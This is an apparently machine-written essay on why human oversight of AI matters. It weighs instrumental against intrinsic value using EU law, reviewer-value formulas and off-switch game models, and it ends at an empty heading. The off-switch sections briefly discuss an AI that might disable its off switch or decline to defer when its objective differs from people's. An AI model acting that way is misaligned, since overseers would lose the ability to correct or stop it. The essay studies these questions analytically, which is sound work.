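# Instrumental and Intrinsic Value of Human Oversight in AI Risk Tradeoffs

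## Two ways to value human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI is people's power to monitor an AI system and to veto, correct or withdraw its decisions. Banks, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use AI to make or shape decisions about people, and lawmakers often respond by requiring a person to stay involved. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion.

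People defend human oversight of AI for two reasons. One is that a human may catch the machine's mistakes. On this view, oversight has instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable because of what it brings about. The other is that people may have reason to run their own lives and institutions, even where a machine would do it just as well. On this view, oversight has intrinsic value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Both reasons support much the same policies while AI systems make mistakes that people can spot, but they start to support different ones when a human check no longer improves results.

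### Forms of oversight

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects. They add that someone who can only watch, or whose stop button does nothing, cannot reduce risk. The definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, also includes the ability to intervene.

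In the tightest form of oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Policy documents call this having a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" monitors a running system and steps in when something looks wrong, as the safety driver of a self-driving car should. In an audit, people check a sample of decisions afterwards. People can also control the system before it runs by setting its goals, the error rates they will accept and the cases it must hand over to a person. And they can revoke its authority, which may mean pressing a stop button or dropping the system for good.

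Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sorts overseers by when they can act. First-degree overseers can change the initial decision, while second-degree overseers, such as auditors or reviewers, can only correct it later. Knowing when overseers act is little help in judging how much of the deciding stays with people. For example, an auditor who reads one file in fifty leaves nearly all the decisions to the machine, while a parliament that can ban the system has final authority over every case without deciding any individually.

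Formal authority to override an algorithm can also have little value. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisors could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Such an advisor catches few errors and can hardly be said to control the system. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) that this is generally true. According to Goldenfein, studies consistently indicate that oversight neither improves performance nor puts automation under human agency, and it gives people responsibility they should not bear. This claim is stronger than the evidence described by Sterz and colleagues, who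 call the research mixed and cite cases in which operators did identify a system's errors.

Laux proposes designing the overseer's job on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated. He takes the idea from democratic theory, particularly the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's "paradox of democracy", which holds that citizens can reasonably trust a government because its institutions are built on distrust of the people who hold office. Laux draws six principles from this for AI: overseers should have to justify what they do, hold their mandate for a limited period, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer for their decisions in court, and work transparently. He intends the principles mainly for public bodies and does not claim that they remove all risk. They serve an instrumental purpose, since a reviewer who must give reasons has less room to rubber-stamp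 decisions. But democracies also limit terms and demand reasons because of the relationship officials ought to have with citizens, so the principles draw on both instrumental and intrinsic value.

### Intrinsic, final and instrumental value

People usually explain instrumental value by repeatedly asking why something is good. For example, it is good that a doctor reviews an AI's diagnosis because she catches errors, and catching errors is good because patients then get the right treatment and so are healthier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes this questioning as eventually reaching something that "just is" good, from which everything earlier in the chain gets its goodness.

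This makes it look as though intrinsic and instrumental were simply opposites. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper that first appeared in 1983, argues that philosophers have run two different distinctions together:

- **Intrinsic or extrinsic** concerns the source of a thing's value. Intrinsic value comes from the thing itself, and extrinsic value comes from its relations to other things.
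- **Final or instrumental** concerns whether we value the thing as an end, for its own sake, or as a means.

People can value something for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value in this way because of the part it plays in their lives rather than the metal it is made of.

*Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) accepts the two distinctions but finds gaps in them. A man who values his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither as an end nor for its effects. So people can value a thing for the sake of something else without treating it as a tool. Langton also points out that a thing can have instrumental value even when nobody values it, as penicillin did before anyone discovered what it could do.

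"Intrinsic value" here means final value in Korsgaard's sense, the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this traditional usage justifiable, provided that the writer does not thereby take a side on whether all such value rests on intrinsic properties. To claim that oversight has final value is to claim that it matters for its own sake because of its place in the lives of the people who hold it or live under it. If "intrinsic value" meant only the value a thing has apart from all its relations, oversight could hardly have any, because a veto is always somebody's veto over something.

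Korsgaard also allows that people can value some things for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Someone who valued oversight this way would think that a competent reviewer's veto has value beyond preventing errors, but that a useless reviewer's veto has none.

### The fixed-outcomes test

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is intrinsically good by imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether it would still be good. This test cannot work for a veto, but we can reverse it by imagining that the human is removed while every outcome stays the same. If nothing of value is lost, oversight was valuable only for its results.

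In this test, "outcomes" must include who gets what, who is harmed, what it costs and all later effects, but not the fact that a person had the final say, because that is what the test removes. Something else must also take over the human's work. Removing a reviewer from a case where she had nothing to correct would show only that she wasn't needed in that case, and would miss the kind of value that depends on usefulness.

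Two hypothetical welfare offices use AI to assess claims. In the first, a caseworker reviews each decision and can overturn it. The second has no caseworkers, but its better AI reaches exactly the decisions that the first office reaches after review, at the same cost.

The same claims go wrong in both offices and the same people suffer for it, so no accuracy or safety is lost without the caseworker. Accuracy and safety are therefore purely instrumental reasons for having one.

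Accountability is harder to classify. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) links oversight to legal liability, which lawyers justify by two outcomes, compensating victims and deterring bad conduct. If the second office compensates its victims as well as the first, that part of accountability survives the caseworker's removal. But the claimant loses a person who made the decision and owes them an explanation, and some will think a claimant should have that regardless of the consequences. The paper's argument from empathy also involves both kinds of value. It describes a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of an undiagnosed disability or trouble at home, and adjusts the assessment. Most of the good here is the fairer assessment, but the student may also value having been heard by someone who understood, and could lose that even if the assessment were equally fair without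 the teacher.

Caseworkers' skill has instrumental value because they get worse at judging claims when they stop doing it, and the office may need them when the system fails. The test excludes this value because it holds later outcomes fixed too. Any remaining value would have to come from understanding a difficult job and doing it well. The philosopher William Frankena included knowledge, understanding and experiences of achievement in his long list of intrinsic goods, which implies that something of value is lost with the skill even if nobody ever needs it again.

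Autonomy, a person's governing of their own life by their own judgment, is the most mixed case, because oversight can be both a means to it and a part of it. Oversight is a means when a caseworker reverses a mistaken refusal and the claimant keeps the income around which she plans her life. If outcomes are held fixed, she has that income with or without oversight. Oversight is part of autonomy when the claimant herself decides which of two training courses to take. Making that choice is part of running her own life, and she would lose that if a machine enrolled her in the same course.

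In the first office, the veto belongs to the caseworker, so removing him takes away no choice that the claimant ever had. Anyone who defends an official's veto on grounds of autonomy therefore also needs to show how the official's control makes the people under it more self-governing.

How much legitimacy an office has, meaning the right to make binding decisions for others, depends on where one thinks that right comes from. If it comes from making good decisions, the second office has as much legitimacy as the first. If it comes from citizens' authorisation, legitimacy may depend mainly on whether citizens can still abolish the system or change its rules, and they might keep that power even if the office had no caseworkers.

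Under this test, someone who defends a caseworker as a matter of dignity cannot offer only error rates as evidence. Thoughtful people can still compare the two offices and disagree, so the test does not settle any of these disputes.

### The purpose of oversight in EU law

EU law does not separate the two values. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. The official aim of this oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". To that end, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone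 acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

That is mainly the language of instrumental value. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the specialist literature often treats oversight as protecting autonomy, understood as a right of self-determination, but that the Act never states this purpose. Earlier EU policy did state it, in non-binding 2019 guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI that based oversight on "the principle of respect for human autonomy" (quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*). Even this wording leaves open whether oversight is a means to autonomy or a part of it.

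The phrase "fundamental rights" makes the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value even less clear. Laux reads the phrase as bringing values as well as safety into Article 14. If the right is protection from discrimination, a human check helps only to the extent that it reduces discrimination. But if people have a right not to have their cases decided by a machine alone, the human's presence is part of respecting that right.

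Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to that second kind of right. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions such as consent. The right does not depend on the decision being wrong, so a person could object even to a system with a perfect record. But the word "solely" limits the protection. In an example from Laux, software recommends which students a university should admit, and Article 22 does not apply if an employee formally makes the final decision. Critics feared that organisations would add a person to rubber-stamp the output, and European data protection authorities responded that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". Corrêa and colleagues also find a concern with results in the case law, reading two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice as linking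 human intervention to fairer decisions.

Official guidance tends to value oversight for its results. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that definition, a human who changes no outcome is not overseeing effectively, so the fixed-outcomes test can have only one answer. Sterz and colleagues likewise assume that oversight should not be an end in itself, though they accept that one could define its effectiveness by other objectives, including human autonomy. Laux says that regulators treat public trust in AI as an end in itself, but gives an instrumental reason for valuing it, which is that people who trust a technology are more likely to use it and so unlock its economic and social potential.

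During the drafting of the Act, the European Parliament proposed that humans should not interfere where this would increase risk or worsen performance. Someone who valued oversight only for its results would want this clause. The current Article 14 does not contain it. The omission leaves room to read the Act as treating oversight as valuable in itself, but does not show that legislators intended this.

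None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. That is a year later than the original date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

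### Where the two values part

An AI risk tradeoff is a choice between ways of using or restricting AI that differ in their expected benefits and harms. Often, one option is to keep a human check, which takes time and money and can either increase or reduce the number of mistakes.

In a hypothetical case, a welfare AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. Caseworkers with a veto correct 60 of those errors but overturn 90 correct decisions, which leaves 230 wrong. Someone who counts only results will remove the veto. Someone who also values human control intrinsically might keep it if they think that control is worth 30 more people getting the wrong decision. If the caseworkers had instead corrected 90 errors and introduced 60, both would keep the veto, at least before considering the cost of the caseworkers' salaries.

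Aircraft makers have faced a version of this choice in practice. Some chose "hard" automation, in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error, while others chose "soft" automation, in which the pilot can override the system. Laux thinks hard automation is more difficult to reconcile with Article 14's demand for effective oversight, but it is adopted for safety, which is also one of Article 14's aims. The intrinsic value of human oversight probably matters little in a cockpit, since passengers want to arrive alive and the pilot is not governing his own life by flying the plane. The case for it is stronger when the decision is about how a person should live or what rules a community should live under.

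The two values can also favor different overseers. If oversight matters only because it catches errors, there is no reason to insist on a human overseer. Corrêa and colleagues note that automated supervision is already preferable for tasks such as monitoring an electricity network, where the volume of data and the accuracy required far exceed human capability. They add that people may deliberately keep humans involved even if machines become able to do all the overseeing. If an automated monitor catches errors better than humans do, people need another reason to keep humans involved. That reason may not require a person to approve every decision. A city could let one AI check another's routine work while its residents keep the power to set the goals and switch both systems off.

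## How to price oversight as a way of catching errors

If an overseer's only role is to catch errors, her value is the average improvement in outcomes from having her there. Decision theorists calculate this by treating her check on an AI system as information that arrives before a choice. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing with it rather than without it.

### A perfect check that costs nothing

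Suppose an AI system proposes an action, such as releasing a payment, and people can let it go ahead or stop it. The action's payoff is U, measured in money or any other suitable unit, and stopping it has a payoff of 0. People do not know U in advance, but they know the probability of each possible value. The expected payoff, E[U], is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability.

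Without a check, people have to treat all such proposals alike. They let everything through if E[U] is above 0 and block everything if it is below, so the best they can get is max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two numbers. A perfect reviewer looks at each proposal and stops only the bad ones. A bad action then yields 0 instead of a loss, which makes the expected payoff E[max(U, 0)]. If her work is free, it is worth the difference:

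E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the value of an action, U, is +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting without a check has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A perfect check blocks every bad action and lets every good one through, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The check is therefore worth 9 − 4 = 5.

Those 5 units are the losses that the reviewer prevents. Her check becomes more valuable as bad actions become more common, until one action in six is bad. At that point E[U] is 0 and the check is worth 8.3. Beyond it, people without a reviewer would do better to block everything, so her value comes from letting good actions through, and there are fewer of those as bad actions increase. When half the actions are bad, the check is worth 5 again. A check is therefore worth most when people would otherwise be indifferent between using the system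 and leaving it off, rather than when the system is at its worst.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss some bad actions and stop some good ones. Let p be the chance that an action is bad, L the loss from a bad action and G the gain from a good one. The overseer stops a bad action with probability h and a good one with probability f. Each bad action she stops saves L and each good one she stops forfeits G, so her correction value is

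pLh − (1 − p)Gf

and the cost of the check, c, then comes off that. If h is 0.8 and f is 0.1, she prevents losses of 4 and forfeits gains of 0.9, which leaves 3.1. She is worth having if a review costs less than that. The rates are only illustrative, and real overseers may do much worse.

A poor reviewer can do harm, because a veto takes effect whether or not it is right. Free information never has negative value, since people can ignore it. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin saves 2.5 by stopping bad actions but loses 4.5 by stopping good ones, which is worse than having no reviewer. To break even here, a reviewer has to be 1.8 times as likely to stop a bad action as a good one.

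That ratio rises steeply as errors become rarer. In the earlier welfare example, caseworkers overturned 60 of the AI's 200 wrong decisions and 90 of its 9,800 correct ones. Although they were about 33 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, they raised the number of errors from 200 to 230. There were 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so if every error counts the same, they needed a ratio of 49 to break even.

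The formula compares review with letting every action through, so it overstates the reviewer's value when running the system unchecked is worse than switching it off. If p were 0.3, the unchecked system would lose 8 per action, and the formula would put the reviewer's value at 11.3. But people could avoid that loss without her by switching the system off, so she really adds only 3.3.

Costs also affect which cases are worth reviewing. Suppose half the proposals have a 4% chance of being bad and half have a 16% chance, so the average is still 10%. Before costs, a review adds an average of 0.64 to each lower-risk case and 5.56 to each higher-risk one. If a review costs 1, reviewing everything nets 2.1 per proposal. Reviewing only the higher-risk half nets 2.28 per proposal overall, with half as many reviews. But often only the AI system can sort the cases, so this gain depends on whether the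 system has an incentive to refer the cases it is unsure of.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models oversight as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can carry out an action without waiting for the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. The robot's only objective is to maximise the human's utility, so both players receive the same payoff, which is U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U.

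Acting at once is worth E[U] to the robot, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human is rational, meaning that she stops the action exactly when U is negative, waiting for her decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of a perfect check is the difference between this and the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this difference is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They show that it equals the smaller of the expected gains from good actions and the expected losses from bad ones. In the example these are 9 and 5, so the check is worth 5.

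The robot benefits from waiting because the human's choice carries information. If she lets the action proceed, it was good, and if she presses the switch, it was bad and stopping better serves the robot's own objective. If the off switch were as uninformative as a lightning strike that cut the power, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which can never beat taking the better of the two. Earlier researchers had tried adding a shutdown rule to a fixed utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

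The more uncertain the robot is, the stronger its incentive to wait. If its beliefs about U form a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18, as in the worked example, waiting on a rational human adds about 5.4. If the standard deviation is only 2, waiting adds about 0.02, because the robot is already nearly sure the action is good. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting, and even a small chance of human error then makes waiting the worse choice.

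The researchers assume that the human is more likely to err when less is at stake, and a parameter β sets how noisy her choices are. In the worked example, with β at 10, she stops 27% of good actions and more than 99% of bad ones, and waiting for her decision is still worth about 2.5. With β at 50, she stops 45% of good actions and 73% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth about −0.4, so the robot serves her better by not waiting for her decision. As an example, the researchers say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch.

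For bell-curve beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², they split the incentive to wait, Δ, into two parts:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as U rises. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. The term before it is what the robot gains because they are not random. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track U.

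In simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

In this game, one number measures both the check's value to people and the strength of the robot's reason to accept it, but only because the two players share a payoff. If an AI system were trained for something else, the same check might be worth 5 to people and have negative value under the system's own objective. The result is therefore a reason to build systems whose objective is to serve people's uncertain preferences, but it doesn't assure us that other systems will defer. The game also treats the off switch as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that could learn about U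 elsewhere might disable the switch, get the information it needs and then decide for itself.

### Errors of different sizes

Assuming that people err less when more is at stake is convenient, but a reviewer may be worst at spotting exactly the rare disaster she is there to prevent. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and the bell curve as well. In their version the robot's best move depends on five numbers:

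- the probability that the action is good
- the average payoff of good actions
- the average payoff of bad actions
- the probability that the human decides correctly when the action is good
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad

In the worked example, waiting for the fallible reviewer is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 7.1. Acting unchecked is worth 4, so waiting is worth 3.1 more, as before. The reviewer formula is therefore a special case of the off-switch game.

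Wängberg and colleagues stay within standard game theory by modelling a mistaken human as a rational one with exactly opposite preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive, and it is an odd way to describe someone who is tired or badly informed. But it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which uses only how often the human is wrong.

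A bigger problem with the averages is that multiplying an average error rate by an average loss gives the right answer only if the reviewer is equally likely to miss large and small losses. Suppose that half the bad actions cause a loss of 5 and half cause a loss of 95, so the average is still 50. A reviewer who stops every small loss and 60% of the large ones has an h of 0.8 and a correction value of 2.2. One who stops every large loss and 60% of the small ones also has an h of 0.8, but her correction value is 4. Review processes with the same overall detection rate can therefore differ in value by nearly a factor of two, and by more if the losses are more unequal. It is safer to record how much of the total loss reviewers prevent than how many errors they catch.

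### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In practice, an AI system often knows some relevant facts that the human doesn't. It may have read the whole codebase or the sensor data, while the human knows what she wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player only some of the facts.

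In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files on the user's computer. The user knows whether she runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
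|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant runs everything without asking, the average payoff is 0.5. If it always asks, the user cannot see which kind of code it has, so her best policy is to approve version 2.0 and refuse 1.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome there is a harmless failure, and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern. She still approves 2.0 and refuses 1.0, but the average rises to 1.75. Compared with never asking, always asking adds 0.5 and asking selectively adds 1.25. This gap exists even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals.

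Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without reducing the payoff. When neither does, giving either player better information never lowers the payoff if both play optimally, but it can change deference in unexpected ways. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks the user when she can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the full number, the assistant asks less often, yet the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The number of cases an AI system refers to people is therefore a poor measure of the value of their oversight.

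All this depends on the human understanding what a request means. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows what happens when she doesn't. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator can't see this from the floor. The robot, in turn, can't see how much she cares about safety compared with speed, which she knows. For a safety-minded operator, the retrieval is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken, so the retrieval looks worth 49 on average.

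Now suppose the robot detects a broken bracket. Asking the operator costs 100 in lost time. If she treats the request as routine, she still expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and approves it. Asking would then change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down. If she instead knows that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she infers from a request that the bracket is broken and stops the retrieval.

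The robot assigns a 50% chance that the operator is safety-minded enough to want the retrieval stopped. Under the better protocol, oversight adds an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. This is the reviewer formula with h at 0.5, f at 0 and the 100 subtracted only in the 30% of cases where the robot asks. Under the routine protocol, oversight adds nothing, even though the robot, operator and off switch are the same.

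Under the better protocol, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator would want the action stopped is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common broken brackets are, because the robot asks only after it has seen one. Tong also describes two ways out of the bad case over repeated rounds. The operator can learn from falling shelves, which is expensive, or the robot can keep asking until she takes its requests seriously, though she will ignore the first one. If the robot asked about sound brackets too, she would learn nothing from its requests. Similarly, an interface that sends people too many approval requests can make the important ones useless.

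### When people cannot rank the outcomes

The discussion so far assumes that the human could rank the two outcomes if she knew the facts. Benavoli and colleagues study the case where she can't. In their model, the human sends the AI examples of her preferences. The AI uses them to estimate her utility, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. Their running example is a risotto recipe with an unknown best amount of butter. If two recipes differ by only a little butter, she may be unable to tell which is better. Deferring to her then leaves both outcomes open, so they assign it a pair of payoffs instead of one, minus a small penalty for the imprecision. Whether deferring is the best move can depend on whether the AI judges the pair by its worse or its better payoff.

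People can also have several goals. A medical treatment might extend life but cause more pain, and a patient may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. The comparison is then clear only if one option is at least as good on every count. Benavoli and colleagues show that if the human is rational and the AI is uncertain about her preferences, no other move is clearly better than deferring. If she also makes errors, the answer varies from case to case. The correction value of a check may therefore not be a single number, because the formula needs G and L on one scale and the people concerned sometimes don't have one.

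The central result of the original game still holds with these changes. When the human is fallible, an AI has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy examples and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A method that kept only a single best estimate, which they compare to an ordinary neural network, never deferred, while methods that also represented their own uncertainty sometimes did. When communication lowers the AI's payoff, an AI without uncertainty has no reason to defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it believes it already knows what she would tell it.

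### The power to take control back

So far this section has considered an AI that acts only once. Handing a job to an AI system usually means letting it act many times, and then people also need to know whether they can take the job back. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice like this open until they know more.

The same example now runs over two periods, and the system's quality persists. With probability 0.9 the system is good and earns 10 in each period, and with probability 0.1 it is bad and loses 50 in each. An irrevocable handover has an expected value of 4 per period, or 8 in total.

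If people can revoke the handover, the first period is still worth 4. If the system is bad, they detect its misbehaviour after the first period with probability d and revoke the handover, which gives them 0 in the second period instead of −50. The second period is therefore worth 9 − 5(1 − d), or 4 + 5d. The total is 8 + 5d, so the power to revoke adds 5d.

The power to revoke is worth 5 if people always detect the fault and 2.5 if they detect it half the time. If they can never detect it, d is 0 and the power is worth nothing as a way of catching errors, although someone who values control for its own sake would still give it some value. Some faults go undetected in this way. For example, when a credit system wrongly turns down reliable borrowers, nobody sees that they would have repaid their loans, so the lender may run the system for years without seeing a reason to switch it off, even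 though it could.

Even with perfect detection, revocation comes too late to prevent the first period's losses. A perfect check on every action from the start would add 10 over the two periods, twice as much as revocation with perfect detection. People may also withdraw a good system by mistake. If they do this with probability g, they lose 9g, so revocability adds 5d − 9g. This is the reviewer formula with the review one period late. They also have to pay for whatever makes withdrawal possible, such as staff who can still do the work.

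The result depends on the system's quality persisting from one period to the next. If performance in each period were drawn independently with the same odds, a disaster in the first period would not change the odds of one in the second. The system would still be worth 4 on average, so people should keep using it, and the power to revoke it would add no value even if they detected every fault.

Being able to revoke a handover can also be a reason to try a system that people would otherwise reject. If the system has a 0.25 chance of being bad, it loses 5 per period on average, so nobody should accept an irrevocable handover. If the handover is revocable and detection is perfect, people expect to lose 5 in the first period and gain 7.5 in the second, for a total gain of 2.5. If they could learn just as much by giving the system a tenth of the work in the first period, they would expect to lose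 only 0.5 in that period and gain 7 in total.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they studied whether to develop wild land. Development is hard to reverse, and people may later learn that the wilderness was worth more than they thought. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing development. Claude Henry published related work in the same year. The extra value of preserving the land is now called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The same reasoning applies to firms making investments they cannot recover, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment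 Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how the environmental and investment literatures relate.

In the two-period example, suppose only an irrevocable handover is available, but outside testing will reveal the system's quality after one period. Handing over immediately is worth 8. If people wait, they get nothing in the first period but then adopt the system only if it is good, which makes waiting worth 9. They should therefore wait, even though the system has a positive expected payoff from the first day.

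Without the testing, waiting would be worth only 4, so the prospect of information adds 5 to the value of waiting. But it raises the best available result by only 1, from 8 to 9. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows more generally that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. He also shows that some of the conclusions change when people can develop part of the land instead of all or none. AI handovers are usually partial too, which is why the small trial did so well.

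AI systems differ from wild land in how people learn about them. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". The 5d from revocability depends on the opposite assumption, that people learn about the system by running it. If that is the only way to learn, people who wait a period learn nothing and get 4 instead of 8. The argument for delay then fails, but there is still an argument for starting in a way that people can reverse.

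The case for waiting therefore depends on when a particular AI system's faults would show up. If testers can find them before release, delay has the value that Arrow and Fisher described. If the faults appear only in use, a small, revocable trial is usually better than waiting, provided that the trial does no permanent damage and people can actually end it. A welfare office that dismisses its caseworkers during the trial may unintentionally make the choice irrevocable, because nobody is left to take over the claims again.

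## What a human check is worth when AI judgment is better

If an AI system's judgment is better than a person's, whether the person should still check it depends first on what the AI is better at. "AI judgment surpasses human judgment" can mean at least four things, and each removes a different reason for a check.

### Four things "better" can mean

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend treatments, and a doctor can veto its recommendations. The AI may be better than the doctor on average at judging the facts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. If so, the hospital has no reason to side with her every time they disagree. But she may still be more accurate on some kinds of scan, which would give the hospital a reason to have her check those.

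*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds this unevenness across AI as a whole. AI systems have overtaken human experts at graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, but robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Human leads have been shrinking across benchmarks, so any list of tasks where humans still lead soon goes out of date.

A stronger claim is that the AI gives better verdicts in every kind of case. If so, the hospital has no kind of scan to reserve for the doctor. She might still catch errors by noticing something odd about a particular patient. But if "every kind of case" covers everything she could notice, including how sure she feels, the AI is more likely to be right whenever they disagree. Her veto then can't make the verdicts more accurate, although it might still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake is much worse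 than the other.

The AI might also know better what people want. If two treatments differ in how much pain they cause and how many months of life they add, the AI might predict the patient's choice better than her doctor can. As in the off-switch game, an AI that already knew a person's preferences would learn nothing by asking, so a human check would not be needed to find out what people want. But the AI might not act on what it knows, just as a fraudster can know exactly what his victim wants and still cheat him.

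Finally, the AI might have better moral judgment. For example, it might be better at deciding who should get the last intensive-care bed when everyone agrees on the facts and on what each patient wants. That would remove the need for a human conscience at the end of the process. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, but only once those AIs are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". This leaves room for human checks until then. Better moral judgment is also the hardest of the four claims to confirm, because a biopsy can show who was right about a tumour and a patient can say whether she got what she wanted, but moral questions have no comparable check.

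All four claims concern how good the AI's judgment is. Whether good judgment gives it the authority to decide is a separate question.

### The same overseer with a more reliable AI

In the worked example, one action in 10 is bad, and an overseer who stops 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones has a correction value of 3.1. Now suppose a better AI replaces the first one, and only one action in 100 is bad. If a good action still gains 10 and a bad one still loses 50, the reviewer formula gives:

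0.01 × 50 × 0.8 − 0.99 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.4 − 0.99 = −0.59

The overseer is as accurate as before, but with the better AI she does more harm than good, even if she works for free, because she has a tenth as many bad actions to stop and slightly more good ones to stop by mistake. With these error rates and payoffs, she breaks even when one action in 41 is bad. She would have to cut her false vetoes from 10% of good actions to below 4% to be worth having. Even a perfect overseer would add only 0.5 per action, so no human check is worthwhile if a review costs more than that.

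Raising the stakes can reverse this. Suppose only one action in 1,000 is bad, but a bad action loses 5,000:

0.001 × 5,000 × 0.8 − 0.999 × 10 × 0.1 ≈ 4 − 1 = 3

This AI makes a tenth as many errors as the one with which the overseer did more harm than good, yet she is worth about as much as she was at the start. More than 99% of her vetoes are mistakes, but she is still worth having because each mistaken veto loses 10 and each correct one saves 5,000.

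The AI's error rate is therefore not enough to decide whether to keep a check. People also need to know how much harm an error does, how often the overseer stops good actions, and whether she can spot the errors the AI still makes. The 80% is her chance of stopping a bad action the AI has already proposed, and it may fall if developers remove the AI's obvious errors and leave ones that she also finds hard to spot. In the high-stakes case, her check breaks even if she catches 20% of the disasters, and below that it is again worse than no check.

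### When people and AI make the same mistakes

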